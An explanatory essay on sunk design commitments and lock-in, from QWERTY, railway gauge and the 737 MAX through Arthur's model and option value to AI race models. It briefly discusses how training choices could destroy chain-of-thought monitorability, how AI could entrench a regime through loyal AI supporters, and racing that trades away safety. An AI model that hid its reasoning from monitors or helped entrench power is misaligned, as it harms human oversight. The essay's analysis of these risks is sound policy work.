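# Sunk design commitments and technological lock-in under competitive pressure

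## What a sunk design commitment is and how to recognise lock-in

A sunk design commitment is a choice about how to build or sell a product that a company has already paid for and that its later choices have come to depend on. Boeing made one in 2011 when, under pressure from a new Airbus model, it put new engines on its 737, a design first built in 1967, instead of developing a new aircraft. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* cites an industry analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Could Boeing have reversed its choice as it learned more about the design, and how much did that choice contribute to the crashes? Similar questions arise whenever a company under competitive pressure settles on a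 design before it knows how safe the design is, as they now do for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time.

### The terms

Economists have studied designs that outlast the reasons for them since at least 1915, when Thorstein Veblen wrote about Britain's undersized railway wagons. The terms they have developed since then are worth using precisely.

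A *design commitment* is a choice about how to build or sell a product that later choices come to depend on. A *sunk cost* is money or effort already spent that nobody can recover. Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, warns project appraisers not to treat all past spending as sunk, because some of what the money bought may still be sellable. For example, a company can recover part of the cost of a warehouse by selling it, but none of the cost of a year of test flights.

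A *switching cost* is the future cost of moving from the present design to another, including lost time and customers. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) traces such costs to investments that are specific to one supplier and that a buyer would have to repeat with any other. An office whose staff have learned one software package must pay to train them again if it switches to another.

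An outcome is *path dependent* when it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates this with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson laid early British railways at 4 feet 8½ inches because he had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Over half of the world's railway routes use that gauge today, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

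*Lock-in* is a state in which a design persists because switching is too difficult or expensive for those who would have to switch, even if another design would have been better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses path dependence to explain how a technology got onto its course and lock-in to explain why that course is hard to leave. A path-dependent outcome need not be locked in. For example, every office in a town may buy the same brand of paper because the first shop happened to stock it, but any office can change brands next week.

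### Why past spending should not count and switching costs should

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to leave sunk costs out of decisions about what to do next. But it adds that something already paid for may have another use, and giving up that use is still a cost of carrying on.

Suppose a company has spent $500 million on design A. It needs another $200 million to finish, and it expects A to bring in $900 million. Its engineers then find a safer design, B, which would cost $300 million from scratch and bring in $1,100 million because customers would pay more for it. The sums still to come, in millions of dollars, are these:

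| Situation | Keep A | Move to B | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building costs and income only | 900 − 200 = 700 | 1,100 − 300 = 800 | B |
| Moving also loses a year's sales, worth 150, to a rival | 700 | 650 | A |
| As above, but the machinery for A would resell for 80 | 700 | 730 | B |
| A year later: A is finished, nobody wants the machinery, and customers need 200 of retraining to use B | 900 | 1,100 − 300 − 150 − 200 = 450 | A |

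The table leaves out the $500 million, and subtracting it from both columns would not change the rankings. It matters only because it reduced the amount needed to finish A from $700 million to $200 million. Where the machinery has a buyer, $80 million of the $500 million was never sunk. If the company had known of B at the outset, it would have compared a profit of $200 million on A with $800 million on B. A year after discovering B, the company is locked in to A, because keeping it is worth $450 million more than moving to B, even though A has become no better or safer.

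*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the general condition that a switch pays only if the discounted present value of its future gains (with later gains counted for less) exceeds the switching cost. In the last row, the gain is $200 million and the switching cost is $650 million.

A manager who keeps A because the company has already put half a billion into it commits the sunk cost fallacy, while one who keeps A because of the $650 million is reasoning correctly. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the company carries on in both cases. Argument may correct the fallacy, but a company held by switching costs will change only if something lowers those costs or makes staying more expensive.

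The table also leaves out everyone except the company and its customers. If A's faults will do $600 million of damage to outsiders and B's will do none, B is better for all parties combined by $150 million, but the company will still keep A unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the damage. Competition widens this gap between the company's interest and society's. The company counts sales lost to a rival as a cost of switching, but society loses little from them because the customers still get a product.

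### David's three conditions

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), a short history of the typewriter keyboard, gives the classic explanation of why switching costs grow over time. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival mechanisms that did not need the layout were already appearing. By the mid-1890s, however, the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers had developed in the meantime on Remington's keyboard. In his account, touch typing introduced three conditions that made switching more costly.

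A typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its keys. David calls this need for the parts of a system to fit together technical interrelatedness. It is even clearer in railways, which, as Puffert points out, almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once. New equipment therefore has to fit what is already there. This keeps the gauge the same, even though none of the track or rolling stock of Stephenson's day is still in use.

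QWERTY also had increasing returns to adoption, meaning that it became more attractive as more people used it. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, and the growing number of trained typists gave other offices a reason to buy the machines too.

Finally, the investment was hard to reverse, especially the investment in training typists. Changing a typewriter's keyboard was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so the manufacturers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. Keyboards were still easier to change than typists' skills in 1985, when Apple was selling a computer with a built-in switch to the Dvorak layout, but David doubted that many people would use it.

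According to Puffert, investment that is hard to reverse creates the switching cost. Gradual change is impractical because parts must fit together and users benefit from using the same technology, while changing all at once requires many independent people to act together. Each may be right to keep the existing technology even when all would gain from switching together.

A single company can switch designs more easily than a population of typists, because its managers can order every department to change on the same day. So David's conditions should matter most where a design also depends on suppliers' factories and customers' habits. They help identify where lock-in is likely, but they don't prove that it has occurred. David presented the keyboard story as an illustration that could not establish how common such lock-in is, and other economists dispute that the Dvorak layout was much better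 than QWERTY.

### Three kinds of commitment in AI

A neural network's *architecture* is its structure, as distinct from the data it learns from. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Most leading models use one architecture, the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the transformer's distinguishing part is an "attention" mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that settle the meaning of a sentence. Weights trained in one architecture usually don't work in another, so a developer that changes architecture must usually train again from the beginning. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and this direct switching cost may be smaller than the loss from falling behind rivals during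 the months spent switching.

A *training paradigm* is the general method by which a model acquires its abilities and behaviour. In the current paradigm, developers first pretrain a language model to predict text across billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

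Many models now also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This chain of thought is *readable reasoning*, text that people or other programs can inspect for signs of trouble. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that later development choices could easily destroy this ability to monitor models. It advises developers, other things being equal, not to train the reasoning to look nice.

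A *product commitment* is a promise, interface, permission or habit of use that customers come to rely on. If a company runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model, a change to that model can break the chatbot. A customer that has reorganised its office around an AI agent (a system that pursues goals with tools such as a web browser) may object when the developer wants to remove some of those tools. The switching cost of a product commitment falls partly on people the developer does not control, much as it fell on the typists.

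Jedlička expects early choices about architecture, data, training and interfaces to leave "foundational imprints", lasting traces in later models and in how people use them. The argument rests largely on analogies with railways and other older technologies, which Jedlička offers as heuristics. They give a reason to look for lock-in in AI but don't show that it exists.

### Other uses of the word

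Writers on AI use "lock-in" for the entrenchment of values or regimes as well as for commitment to a design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI could let a regime last for an extremely long time, partly because it is far easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. Its concern is who holds power and what they value. A company leaves a locked-in design once switching becomes cheap enough, but people living under an entrenched regime may have no way out.

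"Lock-in" can also mean people's dependence on AI. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, use it for reliance so heavy that people lose skills and cannot cope when a service fails. A hospital whose doctors can no longer read scans unaided has that problem whichever design it buys, however good. This dependence also affects product commitments, because customers who cannot manage without a product will resist its withdrawal.

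### Four questions for every case

Cases that look like lock-in are easy to find, because every old design has a history and some design is involved in every accident. Four questions help to distinguish actual lock-in from cases that only look like it.

1. Was a safer design available at the time? Hindsight does not count. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea of lock-in, hold that a market has failed only where somebody could have foreseen the worse outcome and avoided it at a cost worth paying, and they say that nobody has demonstrated such a case. Puffert replies that poor foresight is the normal condition of new technology and a large part of why lock-in matters. For safety both situations are bad, but they differ in what would have helped. If a safer design was on the table, the trouble lay in the company's incentives or judgement. If nobody knew of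 one, a better choice was not to be had, and only a later commitment, or one easier to undo, would have done any good.

2. Did switching costs rise after the commitment? This is the test of lock-in itself. A design may survive because it is good, or because managers cannot bear to write off what they have spent, and in neither case need the cost of leaving have changed. The best evidence is an estimate of that cost at two dates. Failing that, one can look for the things that raise it, such as customers' training or equipment that fits only the one design.

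3. Did competition hasten the commitment or block its reversal? A company may commit early because a rival is about to, or it may see its mistake and carry on because a pause would hand over its customers. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Competition can also work against lock-in, since the owner of a better technology can sell below cost at first to draw users across and recover the money later. Klemperer accepts that this can happen, but judges it more common for latecomers to struggle.

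4. Did the commitment itself cause the harm, or only make it likelier? When the House committee published its findings on the 737 MAX, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), it blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. Each of these could have gone differently on the same airframe. A commitment may narrow the choices that come after it and add to the pressure on the people making them, and still leave them room to avoid the disaster.

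## What economic models say about how a worse design can win

A high switching cost explains why a company keeps a design, but not how the design won in the first place or whether it beat a better one. Economists have built models in which every buyer chooses sensibly and the worse technology can still take the whole market. Arthur (1983) set out the best known of these in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), has more than 13,000 citations. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, says economists had tended to assume that markets choose the best technology, and credits the paper with showing that this is true only under certain conditions.

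### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out. They cannot wait. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them (type R) have a natural preference for A and half (type S) for B, and the order in which they arrive is random. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff to a new buyer rises with the number who have already chosen A (n_A) or B (n_B):

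| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The positive numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption is worth to a new buyer.

An R buyer, who naturally prefers A, chooses B instead once b_R + r·n_B exceeds a_R + r·n_A, which happens when B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Similarly, S buyers choose A instead of B when A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. Both choices depend only on the size of the lead, not on how many people have bought in total.

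In Puffert's numerical example, each type of buyer gets a benefit of 10 from its favourite technology and 8 from the other, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit. The critical lead is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20. If A has 80 users and B has 60, an S buyer gets 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 6 = 16 from B, so one more user of A makes A the better choice. From then on, buyers of both types choose A, and each purchase widens its lead.

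Until then the lead follows a random walk, rising by one whenever an R buyer arrives and falling by one whenever an S buyer does. The leads of +20 and −20 are *absorbing barriers*, because the walk never comes back from them. The odds are the same as for two gamblers who start with £20 each and bet £1 on each toss of a coin until one is broke. One of them is certain to go broke eventually, each is equally likely to, and the average number of tosses is the product of their starting fortunes, 20 × 20 = 400. So the market locks in after about 400 adoptions on average, counting an indifferent buyer as joining the leader.

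Stronger increasing returns bring lock-in much sooner. If each adoption adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, the critical lead falls to 10 and the average wait falls to 100 adoptions.

The same theory gives the odds when the two sides are unequal. A's chance of winning is the distance to B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers, or

s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

Suppose R buyers prefer A by 4 instead of 2. B now needs a lead of 40 to win them over, while A still needs only 20, so A wins two times in three. Unequal numbers of buyers on each side matter even more. With both barriers at 20, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a 69% chance of winning if 51% of buyers naturally prefer it, and a 98% chance if 55% do. Accidents of timing therefore decide the outcome only when the two technologies start out almost equally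 popular. Any claim that a trivial event settled a technology's fate should meet this demanding condition.

Lock-in in this model requires increasing returns. With diminishing returns, as in hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first, buyers turn to whichever technology is behind. The barriers then push the walk back, and each technology ends up with about half the market, whatever order the buyers came in. Arthur also considers improvements that eventually run out. If payoffs level off as a result, A and B may both survive.

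### When every buyer chooses well and the total is worse

Neither technology in that model is better overall, since half the buyers prefer each. A second table in Arthur's 1989 article gives an example in which all buyers are alike and one technology is better in the long run. A buyer gets a payoff of 10 + 0.1n from A or 4 + 0.3n from B, where n is the number of earlier users of that technology. B is therefore worth less at first, but its payoff grows three times as fast with each additional user.

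| Earlier users of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 99 | 19.9 | 33.7 |

The first buyer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4. The hundredth compares 19.9 with 4, because nobody has used B and so it has not improved. The 100 buyers earn 1,495 in total from A but would have earned 1,885 from B. B gives the larger total whenever there are more than 61 buyers.

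The result doesn't depend on luck, because the buyers are identical and can arrive in any order without changing it. Early users of B would have sacrificed something for improvements that only later users enjoyed, and no buyer had a reason to do that.

Someone who wanted to start B could pay buyers to take it. Before anyone has adopted A, the first buyer of B needs a subsidy of 6, the next needs 5.7, and so on until B has 20 users and matches A's 10. These payments add up to 63. Each adoption of A raises the bar:

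| Buyers who have already chosen A | What A offers the next buyer | Buyers of B who need a subsidy | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 63 |
| 50 | 15 | 37 | 207 |
| 100 | 20 | 54 | 435 |

The cost grows roughly with the square of the gap that B has to close, because a wider gap means both larger payments and more people to pay. The benefit of switching also shrinks as more buyers choose A. If m buyers have already chosen A, moving everyone who comes later to B raises their total payoff only if more than 61 + m of them are still to come. After 50 adoptions of A, that means at least 112 further buyers. In a market of 150, only 100 remain at that point, so moving to B is no longer worthwhile, even though B would have been the better choice at the start.

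Arthur concludes that intervention works best early, before the market settles. Later, a small subsidy does nothing, and a large one may drive out the dominant technology altogether. Simulations in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) are consistent with this. Once one technology had won, even changing the strength of the network effects by orders of magnitude was unlikely to dislodge it. When such a change did dislodge it, the market usually locked in to the other technology. The simulations keep Arthur's other assumptions, however, so they test the model's parameter values more than its resemblance to real markets.

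### Dropping a good technology after early bad luck

Buyers in Arthur's model know how much they would gain from each technology today, but often nobody knows this about a new technology until somebody has tried it. Mathematicians study this as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and can learn about one only by using a turn that could have gone to another. Robin Cowan, in the thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse*, applied the problem to a central authority that chooses one technology in each period.

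An example with invented numbers shows how a good technology can lose even when the authority makes no mistake. Technology A is known to succeed in half of all years. Technology B is new and equally likely to be good, succeeding in 70% of years, or bad, succeeding in 30%. The authority values a success next year at 90% of a success this year.

The authority should try B first, because it can use B forever if B turns out to be good. Each failure lowers the probability that B is good, and each success raises it. The best rule is to abandon B as soon as its failures outnumber its successes by two, when the chance that B is good has fallen to about 16%. But even a good B has a (0.3/0.7)², or 18%, chance of reaching that point. The authority then returns to A and learns nothing more about B, so it never has a reason to try B again.

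A more patient authority is less likely to give up on a good B. One that values next year's payoffs at 99% of this year's waits until B's failures outnumber its successes by four, and so gives up on a good B only 3% of the time. One that values next year's payoffs at half of this year's stops as soon as failures outnumber successes by one, and so gives up on a good B 43% of the time.

Some risk of lock-in remains at any degree of impatience. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* describes a 1992 proof by Banks and Sundaram that whenever a gambler who discounts the future and plays optimally picks a machine, there is a positive chance the gambler will stay with it forever.

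In Cowan's model both technologies also improve with use. Because of this learning, the authority eventually knows that it will use only one of them from then on. Without it, the authority could never rule out either technology, because a bad run for one might always make it return to the other. Central control gives a higher expected total payoff than a free market, but it cannot guarantee that the better technology wins. Cowan's simulations also suggest that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and make lock-in to the inferior technology more likely.

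Safety is especially hard to learn about in this way because serious accidents are rare. Suppose each adoption of a design carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster. If the market locks in after 400 adoptions, when one design leads by 20, that design has 210 users. The chance that it has had no disaster is 81%, compared with 98% for a design ten times safer, so a clean record at lock-in is likely with either.

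### The objection from foresight and ownership

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such models leave out the ordinary ways people avoid bad outcomes. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence by how much harm was done and whether anyone could have prevented it.

*First-degree* path dependence means only that a choice has lasting effects. A factory's choice of power system may bind it for decades, but the owner may have taken this into account and chosen well. In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when it was made. People may regret the result, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient, because no better decision was available. *Third-degree* path dependence is an error that somebody could have recognised and avoided for a net gain. It is the only degree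 they count as a market failure, and they think it is rare.

Arthur's second table seems to supply a theoretical example of third-degree path dependence, but Liebowitz and Margolis ask who would know the payoffs it lists. If nobody knows how fast B would improve, choosing A is second-degree. If everybody knows, it is hard to see why buyers would start on A. Informed buyers can all choose B from the outset when each buyer's payoff depends on how many people eventually use the technology. If the payoff depends only on the number of earlier users, they would rather wait and let others go first. Arthur assumes that buyers don't wait. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that in practice something must persuade people to go first, and it can also persuade them to choose B.

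Ownership can change which design wins. Suppose a company owns B, nobody owns A, and 100 buyers are coming. The company pays the first 20 buyers a total of 63 to choose B. From then on, B is worth more to each buyer than the 10 that A would give, and the company can charge them the difference, up to 948 in total. The company only has to foresee the demand and be able to finance the early losses.

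The argument still holds if A has an owner, because the owner of the site that creates more wealth can outbid the other owner. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine two towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner who can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 firms, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and the owner of site B up to 2,090. (By their own method, the second figure should be 1,750, which still leaves B ahead.)

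This is a strong argument against treating Arthur's table as a description of markets. Arthur had stated that his model assumes technologies are open to all, nobody can set their price, and buyers do not act on expectations. But adding foresight does not always prevent lock-in to the worse design. If each user's payoff depends on the final number of users, and everybody expects everybody else to choose A, a buyer who chooses B alone gets 4 instead of about 20. Universal adoption of A is then as self-sustaining as universal adoption of B, even though everyone knows B would be better. Arthur accordingly says in his 1989 article that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

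Arthur considered giving early explorers of a technology a right to compensation from later users, but this kind of ownership also has problems. Latecomers can design around a right that covers only one narrow variant, while a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourages everyone else from exploring.

Liebowitz and Margolis count Cowan's model as third-degree, because a planner who takes the benefits of experiment into account may avoid an undesirable lock-in that separate buyers would fall into. That is true only of the part of the loss that the planner can prevent. The 18% in the example above remains even when the planner does everything right, so it is second-degree.

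### The replies of David and Puffert

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that third-degree path dependence is close to a contradiction. It requires that everybody could gain from moving, even after paying all the costs of negotiation and compensating any losers, and that they know this and still don't move. Rational people would not stay in that situation for long, so David argues that finding few examples of it tells us little about whether history matters.

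As David uses the term, lock-in is closer to a ball resting in a hollow. The hollow may be the lowest point in the area or only a dip in a hillside, but the ball stays until something pushes it out or reshapes the ground. The reasons a market settles on a design may also differ from the reasons it stays with it. Early on, avoiding a worse design may require an agreement with people who are not yet in the market, or who do not yet realise that their interests are connected. Later these people exist and can be found, but there are many of them and each has invested in the existing design.

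David also points out that a remedy that is not worth its price today might have been cheap, or unnecessary, if somebody had acted earlier. In Arthur's second table, launching B costs 63 at the start and 207 after 50 adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis can say that the market corrected itself if a company pays the 207, and that staying with A is efficient if nobody pays because the gain is too small. Either way, they do not count the extra 144 as a consequence of the early choice. They accept that a past choice may have been a third-degree error, but only if somebody knew enough at the time to avoid it.

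Although Puffert holds that poor foresight is normal with new technology, he accepts several of the critics' points about forward-looking behaviour. Owners do try to steer the outcome, but their information and control are imperfect, so it still depends on the order of events. Puffert adds that the three degrees do not account for who wins and who loses. Two outcomes may be equally efficient even though one ruins a company and the other makes it rich.

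The two sides therefore disagree less about what happens than about what to call it. Lewin compares them and finds that they differ mostly in the policy lessons they draw. Even those lessons are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. David advises keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and spending more on finding out before committing, until the expected value of further information no longer covers the cost of waiting. He does not want governments to pick winning technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis ask anyone who alleges a market failure to name a feasible remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it.

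### When the benefits of switching go to outsiders

The objection depends on B's owner being able to charge later users for the benefits they get from B. But the benefits of a safer design may go largely to people who neither buy nor sell it, such as those living near a plant or under a flight path.

Suppose that A and B improve equally fast, and that B is safer but slightly less useful. A pays its users 10 + 0.1n and B pays 9 + 0.1n. Each adoption of A also does an average of 3 in damage to outsiders, while B does none. Both technologies have owners, and everyone knows all the figures, so the conditions are as favourable to the objection as they could be. With 100 buyers the totals are:

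| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs to users | 1,495 | 1,395 |
| Damage to outsiders | 300 | 0 |
| Total for everyone | 1,195 | 1,395 |

B's total benefit to everyone is 200 higher than A's. But A's owner can collect up to 1,495 from users and B's owner only 1,395, so A's owner can outbid B's by 100. Foresight lets A's owner see sooner that A will win, but it does not prevent that outcome.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect those who would gain from a better path to pay for it, or to invent some institution that brings it about. Here, the outsiders would have to offer B's owner a little over 100 to save themselves 300. If there are 10,000 of them, each would save only 0.03, and each would do better to let the others pay. Some do not know they are at risk, and some may not have been born. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that free riders can be a problem, but answer that the owner of the technology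 that creates more wealth can win even if it collects a smaller share of that wealth. That answer fails here, because B's owner collects none of the 300.

By their definition, this would be a third-degree case if a workable rule could have prevented it. They measure efficiency by total social benefit, and they list missing markets and unborn victims among the possible causes of failure. Their argument that such cases are rare is much stronger where users bear the damage themselves. Drivers pay more for cars that protect them, and an airline whose aircraft crash loses passengers. The strength of the argument in any real case therefore depends on how much of the harm fell on customers and whether they could judge the risk when they bought.

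A company that does not pay for damage to outsiders may choose a dangerous design even if it could change designs for nothing. Increasing returns matter when somebody tries to correct that choice, because they can lock the design in by making it expensive to switch.

Suppose a court makes the owner of A pay 3 for each new adoption, equal to the damage it does, and the owner passes this on to buyers. If the rule applies from the start, the first buyer gets 7 from A and 9 from B, and chooses B. If it starts after 20 adoptions of A, the next buyer gets 9 from either one (10 + 2 − 3 from A). If it starts after 50, the next buyer gets 12 from A and 9 from B, so buyers stay with A even though they now bear the full cost of the damage. Staying is the right choice by then, because the next 100 buyers would produce 1,695 with A, after subtracting the damage, and 1,395 with B.

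The rule may still do good, because it gives A's owner a reason to make A safer. But it now comes too late to cause a switch away from A. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that breaking out of lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology, such as a political decision. In this example, the political decision causes a switch only if it comes within the first 20 sales, although the danger is the same throughout.

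## Why a race makes firms commit before they know enough

In the last example, making a company pay for damage to outsiders changed the market's choice of design only if the rule came within the first 20 sales. Hardly anyone can know that early how much damage there will be. The company may not know either, although it could often find out more by waiting. Economists have worked out the value of such waiting and why a race reduces it.

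### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. People can postpone development but cannot undo it, so waiting has an extra value if they may later learn how much the wilderness matters to them. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Environmental economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and gives three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo, and there is something to learn in the meantime.

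Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the two. In Dixit and Pindyck's basic model, a company can pay a fixed cost at any time for a project whose value rises and falls at random. Because investing uses up the chance to wait and see, the company should wait until value divided by cost reaches β/(β − 1), which is greater than 1. If the discount rate r equals the yearly income lost by waiting (as a share of the project's value), then β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where σ measures how much the value fluctuates. With r at 4% and σ at 20% a year, β is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With σ at 40%, it should wait until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost.

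A simpler invented example includes safety. A design would earn a company 50 but has a 30% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost 100. Committing now is worth 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 20. The company could instead spend 10 on a delay that would reveal any flaw, and switch to a substitute worth 20 if the design is flawed. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 31, so the company should wait.

Real tests miss some flaws, so a company that doubts its tests has a legitimate reason not to wait for them. If the delay would reveal an existing flaw with probability p, waiting is worth 10 + 21p, which is more than 20 only if p is above about 48%.

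### How a rival changes the sum

Suppose that a rival takes the whole market with probability q while the company waits. The company pays the 10 whether or not this happens, so waiting is worth (1 − q) × 41 − 10. This falls below 20 once q exceeds about 27%. The company would then commit early, even though it bears the full cost of any flaw and reasons correctly.

Two identical companies can push each other into this position. Say that they split all gains and costs equally if they move together, and that a company that commits alone takes the market:

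| | Rival waits | Rival commits now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 15.5 | −10 |
| Company commits now | 20 | 10 |

Each company does better by committing, whatever its rival does, so both commit and get 10 each. If both had waited, each would have got 15.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither company can escape it by being more careful on its own.

A company with no rival can be just as hasty when outsiders bear some of the damage. If 60 of the 100 in damage falls on people outside the company, the company values committing at 50 − 0.3 × 40 = 38 and waiting still at 31, so it commits. For the company and outsiders combined, waiting is better by 11.

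The two causes need different remedies. Without a rival, a court could get the company to wait by making it bear more than about 63 of the 100. With a rival that has an even chance of taking the market, waiting is worth only 10.5, and the company commits even if it must bear all 100, so a rule or agreement would have to hold back the rival too. Boeing's hurried answer to Airbus and General Electric's fear of being overtaken in reactors, both described in later sections, raise the question of how large q really was.

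Economists have studied pre-emption more formally in *option games*, which add rivals to models like Dixit and Pindyck's. If companies know their own costs but can only guess their rivals', each invests at a point between break-even and the much higher point at which a company with no rivals would invest. The more a company fears being beaten, the closer to break-even it invests.

Competition does not always speed up investment. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two companies that can each start research towards a patent that only one can win. The research may fail, and the patent's value changes at random. In one equilibrium, one company starts early to get ahead of the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other, both wait longer than a single company would, because each fears setting off a race. They can wait partly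 because starting first does not win the patent at once, so the rival still has time to respond. There is much less reason to expect both to wait where the first mover immediately gains a decisive advantage.

### Harms that appear only in use

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, an assumption Hanemann (1985) makes explicit in *Quasi-Option Value*. This assumption often fails for new technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's risks are hard to judge early because its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build other things around it.

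David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. Avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but no one yet knows it is needed. By the time the need is clear, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

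Waiting does not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because people learn little about a technology that nobody uses. Collingridge favoured choices that are easy to correct. In the invented example, suppose that only use reveals the flaw, and that the company first releases the design to a tenth of its customers. It can expect 2 from them (5 in earnings, less a 30% chance of losing 10). Once it knows the result, it can expect 36.9 from the other nine-tenths, less 9 for the delay. The total is 29.9, almost as good as the 31 from a perfect test. But this works only if the flaw shows up in a small trial and a rival doesn't take the other nine-tenths of the market in the meantime.

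Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar argument about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. This is a sound use of option value, although it also justifies the speed at which Anthropic built its earlier models. It leaves out how much harder the designs have become to change since 2023, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma.

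### Models of a race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, has several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is harmless with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

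Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, where μ is the range of capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by d times its chance of winning, which is 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(n × e). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity reduces safety, while a wider range of capability increases it, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins.

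If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team can afford safety equal to its lead divided by e. With any more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. At full enmity, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
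| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing more increases the risk here, a result the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. When teams discover they are close together, the leader has little room for caution. Lower enmity reduces the risk a great deal. In the first row, the 50% risk under ignorance would fall to zero if each team valued a rival's safe win half as much as its own.

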